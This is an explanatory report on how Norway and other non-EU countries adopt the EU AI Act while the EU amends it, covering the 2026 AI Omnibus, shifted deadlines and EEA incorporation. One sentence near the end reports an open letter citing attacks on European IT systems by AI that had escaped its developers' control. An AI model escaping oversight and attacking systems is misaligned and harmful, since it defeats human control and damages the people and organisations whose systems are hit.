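# Adopting the EU's AI Act while the EU is still revising it

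## How countries outside the EU come to adopt its AI law

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin in stages over several years. It applies in all 27 member states, and several countries outside the EU are also writing it into their own law. Some are doing so because a treaty obliges them to, others because they hope to join the EU or think the Act is a good model. Much of this copying was still under way in July 2026, when the EU amended the Act and postponed its heaviest duties.

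Norway, for example, is outside the EU but takes part in its single market through the European Economic Area (EEA), together with Iceland and Liechtenstein. In March 2025 the government announced that it would circulate a draft AI law before the summer, to take effect from late summer 2026 (Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway*, 2025). Most of the EU's rules were to start at about the same time, on 2 August 2026. The ministry sent out its draft on 30 June 2025 and took comments until 30 September, according to the response from Norway's national human rights institution (NIM, *Ny lov om kunstig intelligens*, 2025). Seven weeks later, on 19 November, the European Commission, the EU's executive, which proposes its laws, announced a plan to delay some of the rules for the riskiest AI systems (Armangau, *European Commission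 delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025).

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, when Norway still had no bill before parliament. A few days later the government told the news agency NTB that it would hold another consultation, on the EU's changes, and hoped to present a bill in spring 2027. The ministry had already received just under 150 responses to its first draft, all about the Act as it stood before the amendments. *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (Estep, 2026) also quotes the minister's warning that progress depends on talks with the EU about bringing the Act into the EEA Agreement, so the amendments explain only part of the delay. The new consultation opened on 30 October, according to *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026).

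### What the AI Act requires, and of whom

In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, the legal scholar Smuha describes the Act as essentially product safety legislation. The Act treats an AI system rather like a toy or a medical device, whose maker must ensure it is safe under common European rules before selling it. The rules are stricter for systems that pose more risk.

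The 2024 text of the AI Act banned eight practices outright, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, now lists nine, because the 2026 amendments added a ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

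High-risk systems are the tier below the banned ones and carry the heaviest duties. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a car or a medical device (Annex I lists these laws), or because of what people use it for. Annex III lists these uses, which include sorting job applications, detecting cheating in exams and scoring people's credit. Systems that pose a lesser risk of deception must meet transparency rules. A chatbot's users must know that they are dealing with a machine, and synthetic images, audio, video and text must be marked as synthetic. Most AI systems fall into none of these groups and have no new duties.

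During the negotiations, the EU's legislators added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Makers of these models must keep technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they trained the model on. Makers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have further duties, such as adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents.

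Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. For example, a firm that makes software for ranking job applicants is the provider, and an employer who uses it is a deployer. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must set up risk management, check the quality of the data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and enter the system in an EU database. Deployers that are public bodies, or that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it.

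Few providers would want to work out alone what "appropriate" data quality or accuracy means. EU product law usually relies on harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Much of the practical content of the high-risk rules is therefore outside the Act, in standards that these bodies were still writing when Smuha described them.

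National authorities and the Commission divide enforcement. Each member state names authorities to monitor its market, receive complaints and investigate. Some high-risk systems also need an assessment by a notified body, a testing or certification organisation that a member state has approved. The Commission supervises general-purpose models directly through its AI Office, and a European AI Board coordinates the national authorities. Fines for the worst breaches can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

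The Act also applies to providers based outside the EU if they place a system on the EU market, and to deployers based outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. A Norwegian or Colombian company that sells AI to EU customers therefore has to follow the Act whatever its own parliament does. When a country copies the Act, it decides which systems its own employers, banks and public offices may use on its own residents, and under what conditions.

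In its original version, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* had four main dates:

- 2 February 2025: the definitions, a duty to train staff in "AI literacy", and the prohibitions.
- 2 August 2025: the rules for general-purpose models. By the same day member states had to name their authorities and pass laws on penalties.
- 2 August 2026: most of the rest, including the high-risk uses in Annex III and the transparency rules, along with the start of enforcement.
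- 2 August 2027: the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products.

This was the timetable available to foreign drafters in 2024 and most of 2025. The European Commission's amended *Timeline* now lists the high-risk dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

### Why a non-member cannot simply apply an EU regulation

The EU legislates mainly through directives and regulations. A directive sets a result that member states must reach by a deadline, and each national parliament then passes its own law to reach it. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies without that step. The Act's closing words, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, make it "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", so a court in Lisbon or Warsaw can apply the text as it stands. National parliaments still have to fill some gaps, such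 as naming the authorities and setting penalties, but they don't rewrite the duties.

This direct effect comes from EU membership. Outside the EU, a regulation has force only if an act under national law or a treaty gives it force, and the same applies to any amendment. Member states get the new dates automatically, but other countries do not, and this causes most of their trouble.

The legal scholars Krivokapić and Muftić (2026), in *Transposing the EU Digital Acquis*, see a gap in the EU's enlargement policy. (The "acquis" is the body of EU law that a new member must accept.) The EU designed its accession talks when directives dominated, and a candidate could prepare by writing a national law, as members did. Since then the EU has adopted more than thirty major digital laws, and Krivokapić and Muftić point out that the core of them are regulations. A candidate must be ready to apply these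 on the day it joins but cannot apply them earlier, and it has no official EU guidance on what to do in the meantime. It also cannot copy a national version from a member state, because no member state had to write one.

Copying the Act's wording is also hard. In the 2024 text, a provider "places on the market" a system by making it available for the first time on the *Union* market, and an importer is someone in the Union who brings in a product from a third country. A Serbian drafter has to decide what each such phrase should mean in Serbia. Other definitions rely on other EU laws. "Personal data" has the meaning it has in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and "market surveillance authority" depends on a 2019 regulation on product checks. A country that copies the Act therefore also adopts parts of these laws, which the EU can change separately.

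### Treaty, candidacy and choice

Of the countries outside the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are the most closely tied to its law. The EEA Agreement gives their companies access to the single market, and in return the three states adopt the EU law that governs it. The AI Act is labelled "Text with EEA relevance", as is the amending act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The label does not make either act binding outside the EU; the EU and the EEA states must first agree to add the act to the EEA Agreement, with any adaptations they negotiate. Norway's parliament must then consent. The ministry's note on Europalov, a Norwegian website that tracks EU legislation, lists the AI Act as needing a reservation under Article 103 of the agreement, which covers decisions that require parliamentary approval.

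Adopting the Act lets companies in the EEA states compete on equal terms with those in the EU. Norway's trade minister said in 2025 that it would help Norwegian companies compete because they would be "following the same rules as the rest of Europe". That benefit depends on Norway's rules continuing to match the EU's. Computer Weekly's *EU regulation sharpens fear of Norwegian AI exodus* reported both the government's wish to keep its statute compatible with EU law and AI firms' fear that Norway would adopt strict rules in a hurry while the EU was under pressure to loosen them. The EEA Agreement lets experts from the three states advise the Commission while it prepares a proposal, but the states have no vote when the EU adopts or amends the law.

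Candidate countries, which the EU has formally accepted as applicants, are in a looser position because no treaty gives them a fixed date for adopting an AI law. Most have an association agreement in which they promise to bring their laws gradually closer to the EU's, a process called approximation. The accession talks add a more detailed programme, divided into chapters, with digital policy in chapter 10. *AI laws and regulation in Serbia*, by the international law firm CMS, describes alignment with the AI Act as an expected part of Serbia's accession obligations, with no precise timeline. Serbia has nevertheless gone ahead with a draft law. According to the business association NALED, which sits on the government's working group, the draft has the same risk classes as the EU's law and includes a new AI Agency and a register of high-risk systems.

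The main benefit for a candidate country is EU membership, which may be a decade away or may never come. A matching AI law does not in itself open the EU market to Serbian companies, which remain third-country providers under the Act. Alignment can bring benefits at home in the meantime, above all for people whom an AI system might treat unfairly, and Krivokapić and Muftić consider these a good reason to align early in selected areas. Candidates have no vote on amendments to the Act. They can ask for transitional periods when they negotiate entry, but they must eventually accept EU law as it stands when they join, including every amendment made since they copied it.

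Other countries copy the Act voluntarily. Smuha noted in 2025 that governments in other regions, including Colombia's, had begun to look at it as a possible model, "to be adapted, improved, or explicitly deviated from". They are likely to gain a ready-made structure, which spares a small ministry years of design work, and rules that are somewhat familiar to companies that already have to meet the EU's. These countries have no seat in the EU's procedure and can at most answer a public consultation, as any outsider can. But they have no obligation to follow an amendment. They can choose to ignore it if they notice it and are content to keep a law based on an older version of the Act.

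### Who may carry the cost, and what can come apart

When the EU changes a law that other countries have copied, the burden can fall on five parties. The *government* of the copying country may have to draft, consult and legislate again. Its *regulators* may have hired and trained people for duties that then start later or change. Norway, for example, chose its communications authority, Nkom, as coordinating supervisor in March 2025, more than a year before the EU settled the new dates. *Companies* may have paid to comply with a superseded text, or may face one set of rules at home and another in the EU. The *people affected* by AI systems, such as a job applicant screened out by software, may wait longer for protection or lose it. The *EU* may have to reopen talks with its neighbours, or find that their laws no longer fit its own.

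A postponement can help some parties and hurt others. It can save a company money while leaving a job applicant without a remedy for another year. It can also spare an unprepared regulator a public failure, but waste the money a prepared one spent getting ready.

Three kinds of mismatch produce such costs. The first is a mismatch in *timing*, where both places have the same rule but it starts on different days. The EU's transparency rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, but Norwegians went without because Norway had no equivalent. A country that enacted the original dates and did not update them would have the opposite problem, because high-risk duties would bind its companies before they bound anyone in the EU.

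A mismatch in *content* exists when the rules differ. A faithful copy of the 2024 text prohibits eight practices, while the EU prohibits nine from 2 December 2026. The difference remains until someone amends the copy, unless its drafters wrote it so that EU changes apply automatically or so that it takes effect only on the day of accession.

The mismatch in institutions would exist even if the EU never amended the Act. Some parts of the Act work only within the EU: the Commission's supervision of general-purpose models, the AI Board, the EU database, and the system by which member states notify testing bodies to one another. A non-member can set up a market surveillance authority, but it can hardly set up a second AI Office and expect the largest model developers to answer to it. Krivokapić and Muftić advise candidate countries to build the national institutions and leave out the Commission's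 functions, since the Commission will take these over on accession anyway. Until then, a copied law either assigns those functions to no one or gives them to a national body that lacks the capacity to perform them. Amendments can also change the division of work within the EU. If one moves a duty from national authorities to the Commission, a non-member has no equivalent body to take it over.

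## How the EU changed its AI Act before the main duties applied

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published two proposals to amend EU digital law. The first, COM(2025) 836, covered the AI Act and became known as the AI Omnibus (an omnibus is a bill that changes several laws at once). The second, the general Digital Omnibus, covered the GDPR and the EU's laws on data and cybersecurity. The AI Omnibus was more urgent because the rules for the high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. Without an amendment by then, companies would have to meet duties the Commission wanted to postpone.

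The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, both had to agree to the changes. Each settled its negotiating position in March 2026. Talks between them failed in April, but they reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The EU published the amending regulation on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later, on 27 July, rather than after the usual twenty days. The EU justified the hurry in the preamble by citing the "imminent general application" of the Act, which was due six days after the amendments took effect.

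Foreign drafters had no reliable text to copy during these eight months. The 2024 Act was still the law, but from March neither the Council nor Parliament wanted to keep its dates for the high-risk rules. The Commission's proposal was also a poor guide, because it lacked the ban on sexual deepfakes that both institutions added in March. It would also have ended companies' own duty to train staff in AI literacy, which Parliament kept in a weaker form.

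Even small details were hard to predict. Makers of generative AI systems had to mark synthetic content from 2 August 2026, and the Commission proposed six extra months for systems already on the market. The Council agreed, Parliament wanted three months, and the final text gives four. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a Spanish law firm's account of the bill, attributes the four months to a last-minute agreement in the negotiations.

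### Why the start dates are fixed

The Commission had first proposed start dates that depended on when it decided that harmonised standards or other compliance tools were available. The Annex III duties would apply six months after that decision, and the duties for AI in regulated products twelve months after it. If no decision came, the duties would start anyway on a final date. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) noted that the delay could last 16 months at most.

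The idea is appealing because providers can't follow standards that don't exist yet. But a company planning to launch a hiring tool in early 2027 would not have known whether the duties would apply on launch day, because that would have depended on whether the Commission judged the standards ready. The Council and Parliament both rejected the mechanism and wrote fixed dates into the law.

EU lawmakers chose the latest dates the Commission's version allowed, so the duties can no longer start sooner if the standards are ready early. If the standards are late again, the duties will still begin in December 2027 unless the EU passes another amendment.

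A fixed date is easier for another country to copy than the original mechanism. Under that mechanism, either the country's own start date would have depended on a decision the Commission makes for the EU market, or its government would have had to judge the standards itself.

### What the amendments changed

The last column of the table describes a country that copied the 2024 text, dates included, and has not updated it.

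| Rule | 2024 text | Amended text | Effect in the EU | Country that keeps the 2024 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 | Looser | Duties start 16 months before the EU's |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 | Looser | Duties start 12 months before the EU's |
| National sandbox (a supervised scheme for testing AI) | Running by 2 August 2026 | Running by 2 August 2027 | Looser, for governments | Regulator must open one a year sooner |
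| Marking synthetic content | From 2 August 2026 | Same date, but 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Looser | Older systems get no extra time |
| Banned practices | Eight | Adds sexual images without consent and child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026 | Stricter | AI law has no such ban |
| AI literacy | Ensure, as far as possible, that staff know enough | Take measures to support staff's learning, with no set level | Looser | Employers keep the heavier duty |
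| Mid-sized firms | Same rules as large firms | Simpler paperwork and a lower ceiling on fines | Looser | Firms lack the relief of EU rivals |
| Machinery | AI Act applies directly | AI requirements move into the EU's machinery law | Mostly a transfer | Machine makers answer to a different law than in the EU |
| AI Office | Supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model | Sole supervisor of most of these, and of AI in the largest platforms and search engines | Stricter enforcement | National regulator has the job or nobody does |
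| Sensitive data for correcting bias | Open to providers of high-risk systems | Open to other providers and to deployers too, if strictly necessary | Looser | Fewer firms may use such data |

The law firm Steptoe points out that the amendments don't suspend duties that had already started. The earlier prohibitions and the rules for general-purpose models continued to apply, so laws copied from those parts needed little updating.

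The new ban on sexual images can cover general image generators as well as "nudification" apps. A provider breaks it by selling a system made to produce such images. A provider also breaks it if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and there are no reasonable safeguards against them. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make such images. The Commission's overview page lists the additions as a single ninth prohibition, but the regulation inserts two. The 2024 text has neither, so a country that adopted it would have to rely on its criminal law or pass an amendment.

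The relief for mid-sized firms applies to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. For most breaches, the maximum fine for a large company is a fixed sum or a share of its turnover, whichever is higher, while for a small mid-cap it is now the lower of the two. A foreign legislator who wants to offer the same relief must also decide which firms count as small mid-caps, because the amended Act takes its definition from a separate Commission recommendation.

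The rules for machinery are harder for another country to copy. Parliament had wanted to move all the main product laws, including those on medical devices and toys, out of the AI Act's direct reach, but the final text moves only the machinery law. The Commission must now add AI requirements to that law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A country that copies only the amended AI Act would have a gap in its rules for machinery until it also adopts the machinery law and these additions, which the Commission has not yet written.

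The regulation also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether AI in a product is high-risk. AI that serves only convenience, performance or user assistance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone. The EU says the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk. Countries that keep the old definition will have a somewhat larger high-risk category than the EU, and their manufacturers may have to certify systems that competitors in Germany need not.

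The changes also gave new powers to the AI Office, a body that a country outside the EU can hardly reproduce. The Office can now inspect business premises, demand access to AI systems, impose fines and add daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily income or turnover. The Commission estimated that the Office's new tasks would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff.

### Late standards and late authorities

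The European Commission gave two main reasons for the delay in the explanatory memorandum to its proposal. European standards bodies had not finished the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, and member states were late in naming their authorities and the bodies that assess conformity. The final law repeats both reasons and adds that keeping the original date risked "a significant increase in implementation costs".

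The Commission received 718 responses to three consultations in spring 2025 and 513 to a call for evidence that autumn. Another 106 small and medium-sized firms responded through a separate panel. The Commission estimated that the proposal could save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million in administrative costs. It did not carry out a full impact assessment because it regarded the changes as technical and saw "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared".

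The memorandum doesn't give the number of member states that missed the August 2025 deadline to name their authorities, but Euronews (2025) quoted the head of TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, as saying that "many" had. Until those states named their authorities, they could not officially notify testing bodies, and providers that needed an outside assessment would have nobody to carry it out.

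The two delays do not have the same legal weight. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, argues that the debate blamed the standards too much. Harmonised standards are voluntary, and a provider can show compliance in other ways, but the Act cannot work without national authorities to enforce it. On this view, the member states voted to give themselves more time for work they had not done. Caroli is right about the law, but most smaller companies would struggle to prove compliance without a standard, so the missing standards were also a practical problem.

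Countries outside the EU face both obstacles. They would use the same European standards, and a government that enacted the Act on the 2024 timetable would have had to enforce it without those standards. Waiting therefore had some merit for these countries even before the Commission proposed a delay.

### Did people lose protection?

The Commission said in its memorandum that it did not expect the proposal to change the Act's impact on fundamental rights, because the proposal changed neither which systems were regulated nor the requirements on them. According to the preamble to the final law, the level of protection will not be reduced. The claim is mostly fair for the requirements themselves, since a provider of hiring software, for example, will still have to check its data, document the system and build in human oversight.

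The delay gives companies more time to meet the high-risk requirements, and for some systems they may never have to meet them. The Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The amended law also clarifies that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling others of the same type and model without new obligations. Postponing the start date by 16 months therefore extends the exemption to systems first sold during those months. An applicant rejected in 2029 by a hiring system first sold in 2027 may have none of the high-risk protections that would have applied under the old dates. Systems intended for public authorities are a partial exception, since their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

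This is the strongest evidence against the Commission's claim. The narrower definition of a safety component is also evidence against it, because the final law changed which systems count as high-risk. The new ban is evidence for the claim, because it gives people in the EU a protection that the 2024 Act did not contain.

Civil society groups called the November package a rollback of digital rights. Much of their criticism concerned the GDPR, but the AI proposals also drew objections. The Good Lobby, a civil society organisation, is concerned less about regulation versus innovation than about who can understand and use the Act. If only well-resourced companies can do so, the people affected by AI systems in schools, jobs and policing will be the least able to challenge those systems. The omnibus does little about this, and its added exceptions and new dates make the Act harder to follow.

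Banks welcomed the high-risk delay, but from August they still had to tell customers when they were talking to a chatbot (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). Other businesses wanted the EU to go further. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' federation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was retreating from simpler data protection rules.

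The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo supports simplification but thinks the EU achieved very little of it. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she writes that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". A provider that lacked a standard in 2026 may still lack it when the new date arrives. In her view, the Act's problems lie in its design. The same standards are meant to serve healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that works in one field may mean little in another. Few testing bodies are competent under several product laws at once. The threshold for a model with "systemic risk" is 10²⁵ floating-point operations used in training, and only a few leading developers can say confidently whether they have crossed it. She does praise the ban on sexual deepfakes, because there the EU identified a specific problem and fixed it.

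Raposo underrates how much a fixed date helps a company or regulator that has to hire people. But her main point should worry a government waiting for the EU to finish. If the faults are in the Act's design, the EU will have reasons to amend it again after the new dates arrive, and a country that copies it in 2027 may be no safer than one that copied it in 2025.

### What can still change inside the AI Act

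Much of the remaining change will need no vote by a parliament. European standards bodies are still writing the harmonised standards, and the amended Act requires the Commission to request more, so that manufacturers can comply with the AI Act and the law covering their products together. New standards can change what companies do to comply with a copied statute even if its text stays the same. The standards bodies' work is hard for outsiders to follow. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026), the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, asked the Commission to make the process more open.

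Guidelines have a similar effect. The Commission's memorandum lists twelve sets of guidelines in preparation, on subjects from the classification of high-risk systems to responsibility along the supply chain. The Commission has also published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that deployers will have to use the final template and send the results to their national authority. A ministry outside the EU could adopt the template too, but it would have to keep track of later revisions.

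The Commission can also change parts of the Act itself through delegated acts, a kind of secondary law. A delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. The Commission can use delegated acts to add or remove uses on the high-risk list in Annex III and to adjust the threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Any use it adds must belong to one of the list's existing areas and be at least as risky as the uses already there. The Commission's powers over Annex III and the threshold run for five years from 1 August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this.

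The AI Omnibus also gave the Commission a power that it must use by 2 August 2027. Where a product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, the Commission must specify which AI Act duties it will limit for products covered by that law. Nobody copying the Act today can know which duties will be limited. The limits could affect medical devices, lifts or toys.

The next few years already have a crowded calendar:

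- 15 January 2027: comments close on the template for fundamental rights impact assessments.
- First quarter of 2027: the Commission plans to complete its "digital fitness check", a review of how the EU's digital laws work together.
- 1 August 2027: guidelines are due on combining the AI Act with product laws.
- 2 August 2027: the Commission must have adopted the limits on duties for regulated products.
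- 2 September 2027: guidance is due on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale.
- 2 August 2028: the Commission must report on whether to change the areas in Annex III, the transparency rules and the system of supervision.
- 2 August 2029: a full evaluation of the Act is due, with proposals for amendments if necessary.

The Commission must also consider each year whether to change the high-risk list and the prohibitions. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, describes the fitness check as a second step in simplifying the EU's digital rules, after the two omnibus proposals. The fitness check could therefore lead to more amendments before the Annex III duties begin.

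Some future changes could tighten the Act. Uuk reports that several organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have asked EU leaders in an open letter to enforce the rules for the most advanced models in full. They cite attacks on European IT systems by AI that had escaped its developers' control. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. Another serious incident could persuade the EU to tighten the rules for models while it simplifies those for products.

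### The other omnibus

The general Digital Omnibus was still not law in early December 2026. It matters to anyone copying the AI Act because the Act leaves most questions about personal data to the GDPR. The EU could therefore make it easier for developers to train AI on personal data without changing the AI Act's text. If it did, countries with GDPR-style privacy laws would have to decide whether to follow that change too.

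The Commission's original proposal would have changed the definition of personal data, which determines when the GDPR applies. An early Council draft left out several changes to the GDPR's core, including the new definition and a revision of the rules on automated decisions. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed that draft in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By 21 May the Council's presidency had issued a third compromise text. A Council progress report describes broad convergence on data protection and slower work on the rules for sharing other data.

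The governments agreed their common position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers so that the data no longer points directly to a person. The Council also wants to make AI training easier. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) criticises the position for opening personal data to AI training and weakening privacy. Citing a leaked paper, the Austrian privacy group noyb had earlier accused the Council's Irish presidency of putting AI companies' profits ahead of Europeans' fundamental rights.

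Parliament has had more trouble. Its members tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The Swedish federation Svenskt Näringsliv reports in *Digital Omnibus* that negotiations in Parliament paused after a split within the European People's Party, the largest group. Parliament must agree on its own position before it can negotiate a final text with the Council, so a foreign drafter cannot yet tell how the GDPR provisions that underlie the AI Act will read, or when they will change.

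## Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein: bound to follow EU law

Under the EEA Agreement, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein can in principle refuse a new single-market law, but the agreement then provides for suspending the part that the law affects. The Norwegian government never wanted to refuse the AI Act. In a December 2024 memo, which appears on Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, the digitalisation ministry called the Act acceptable and promised to adopt it quickly to keep Norway's rules in line with the EU's. Two years later, the Act still does not apply in any of the three countries.

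### From EU regulation to Norwegian law

An EU regulation passes through five stages before it binds a company in Oslo.

1. The three states assess it together through the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). Their experts consider whether the law belongs in the EEA Agreement and whether parts of it need adapting. For the AI Act, even the first question took time. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not carry the "EEA relevance" label. The Council added it in December 2022, and a Norwegian working group agreed in autumn 2023.
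2. They negotiate adaptations with the EU. An adaptation is a short text that sets out how the law works outside the EU, for example which body replaces the Commission. Otherwise the regulation enters the agreement word for word, so Norway cannot use this stage to soften duties it dislikes.
3. The EEA Joint Committee, where the EU meets the three states, adopts a decision adding the law to the agreement. The three must speak with one voice, so a doubt in Reykjavik also holds up Oslo and Vaduz.
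4. National parliaments may have to consent under Article 103. Norway will make this a condition for the AI Act because the Act requires new legislation and costs public money. The states have six months to report that they have met such conditions.
5. Norway passes a law of its own. Its draft would make the EU regulation apply as Norwegian law, with extra sections on authorities, testing schemes and penalties.

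This process can take a long time. According to the Norwegian parliament's *Informasjonspakke fra faggruppe på EØS/EU* (2026), 595 EU acts had taken effect in the EU but were not yet in the agreement on 8 April 2026. For 214 of them, the EU's compliance date had passed less than six months earlier, but the list also included rules on genetically modified food from 2003. Parliamentary consent also caused delays. The six-month deadline had expired for 26 Joint Committee decisions, up from 19 in October 2025.

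The procedure can also be quick. In 2018 the three states took over the GDPR within two months of its start in the EU.

Norway loses some goodwill because of the backlog. A Commission representative criticised it at a meeting of parliamentarians in Vaduz in May 2026. In its work programme for European affairs, *Arbeidsprogrammet for EU- og EØS-saker 2026*, the Norwegian government acknowledges that it depends on EU states' willingness to include Norway in projects outside the agreement. The government lists reducing the backlog as one way to earn that willingness.

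### Amendments need the same treatment

The Joint Committee adds a specific version of a law to the agreement. When the EU amends that law, the three states keep the old version until the Committee adopts another decision, and their parliaments may have to consent again.

In an extreme case, the EU amended its procedures for state aid (government support for companies) in 2013, but the Norwegian government did not put the necessary bill before parliament until March 2026. A more ordinary case concerns financial benchmarks, the reference rates that banks use in loans and other contracts. The EU changed the scope of its benchmark rules in May 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. In July 2026 the Norwegian government still listed the change as ready for incorporation, subject to parliament's consent (Regjeringen, 2026).

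Delays like these would matter for the AI Act because the EU can change much of it without passing a new law. If the Commission added a use to the high-risk list, a Swedish company would get new duties, but its Norwegian competitor would not have them in Norway until the Joint Committee acted. The Commission also adopts detailed rules under the Act, such as its regulation of 20 July 2026 on how it will evaluate general-purpose models and fine their makers. The ministry has already judged that regulation relevant to the EEA, in a memo of 12 November on Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026).

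Courts can also change what the Act means in practice. On 28 July 2026, the EU's Court of Justice received a request to interpret it, so the court may settle part of its meaning before Norway adopts any of it.

The AI Omnibus is subject to the same procedure. In June 2026 Stortinget's researchers explained that it would have no effect in Norway for the time being, because the AI Act itself was not in the agreement. The three states can therefore save work by adding the Act and its amendments together. The ministry has planned to do so since at least May, when it said that Norwegian rules should start as soon as possible after the amended Act enters the agreement. If the three states had finished with the 2024 text in early 2026, they would have had to start again in July. The package still involves other laws, because the EU's amending regulation also changes those on civil aviation and machinery.

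### Who would do the Commission's work?

Institutions may be the hardest part of the negotiations. The EEA has two separate enforcement systems. The Commission supervises the EU side, while the EFTA Surveillance Authority (ESA) supervises Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and the EFTA Court hears disputes. So the three states do not have to take orders from EU bodies in which they have no vote.

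The AI Act does not fit this arrangement well, because it lets the Commission act directly against individual companies. In its 2024 memo, the ministry identified two powers that would need adapting: supervision of general-purpose models and supervision of AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model.

The ministry returned to the problem in its first consultation paper in 2025. It noted that EU institutions cannot make decisions that bind people or companies in Norway, and left the solution to the adaptation text. Nav, the country's welfare agency, responded in *Høringssvar fra Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet til ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025). It understood that the Commission could penalise developers of general-purpose models, but found it unclear how the rules on supervision and penalties would affect models developed in Norway. It added that Norwegian public bodies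 might one day develop such models.

ESA could take over the Commission's role for the three states, but it would need staff who could evaluate the most advanced models. The Commission could act directly in all 30 EEA countries, which would be simpler but constitutionally awkward. As a compromise, the Commission could prepare the decisions and ESA could formally adopt them. The EU and the three states agreed on a similar arrangement for financial supervision in 2016, which lets ESA make binding decisions based on drafts from the EU's agencies.

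People in Norway use general-purpose models from abroad, so the stakes may be higher than the ministry's November memo suggests when it notes that few or no Norwegian companies make such models. Under the July regulation, the Commission can take urgent measures against a provider, including keeping a model off the market, even before it formally opens a case. If it kept a model off the EU market, the model could stay available in Norway unless a body with authority there made the same decision. The AI Omnibus has increased the number of cases in which this could happen by making the AI Office the sole supervisor of more systems.

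The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives some idea of how long this could last. The EU adopted it in 2022, and by June 2026 it was still outside the EEA Agreement. The newspaper VG, as summarised by Stortinget's researchers, reported that the delay comes from a disagreement with the Commission over who should enforce the minimum age Norway wants for social media. The law professor Halvard Haukeland Fredriksen told VG that the question was whether ESA or the Commission should enforce the law and impose fines in Norway. The AI Act involves no age limit, so its negotiations may be easier, but they raise the same constitutional question.

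Part of the AI Act may never enter the EEA agreement, which does not cover police and criminal justice. The ministry therefore expects the Act's rules on law enforcement, including limits on live facial recognition by the police, to fall outside the agreement. It said it would consider whether they belong instead under Schengen, the cooperation on borders and policing in which Norway also takes part. The justice ministry held a separate consultation in connection with the Act from 21 November 2025 to 26 January 2026. Until Norway settles how to treat the law enforcement rules, people there cannot assume that adopting the Act will give them all the protections in its text.

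### One Norwegian law, two consultations

The ministry prepared its draft while the EU was moving towards a different text.

| Date | EU | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | First prohibitions apply | No equivalent |
| March 2025 | 2024 timetable still stands | Government plans a law for late summer 2026 |
| 30 June to 30 September 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models start in August | First consultation |
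| November 2025 | Commission proposes the AI Omnibus | Ministry has the responses to its first draft |
| May 2026 | Parliament and Council reach a deal | Ministry says it will consult on the changes |
| July and August 2026 | Amendments, then transparency rules, take effect | Government confirms the delay |
| 30 October 2026 | Amended Act in force | Second consultation opens |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI-made sexual images without consent applies | No equivalent in AI law |
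| Spring 2027 | Further guidelines in preparation | Government hopes to present a bill |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses start | No date fixed |

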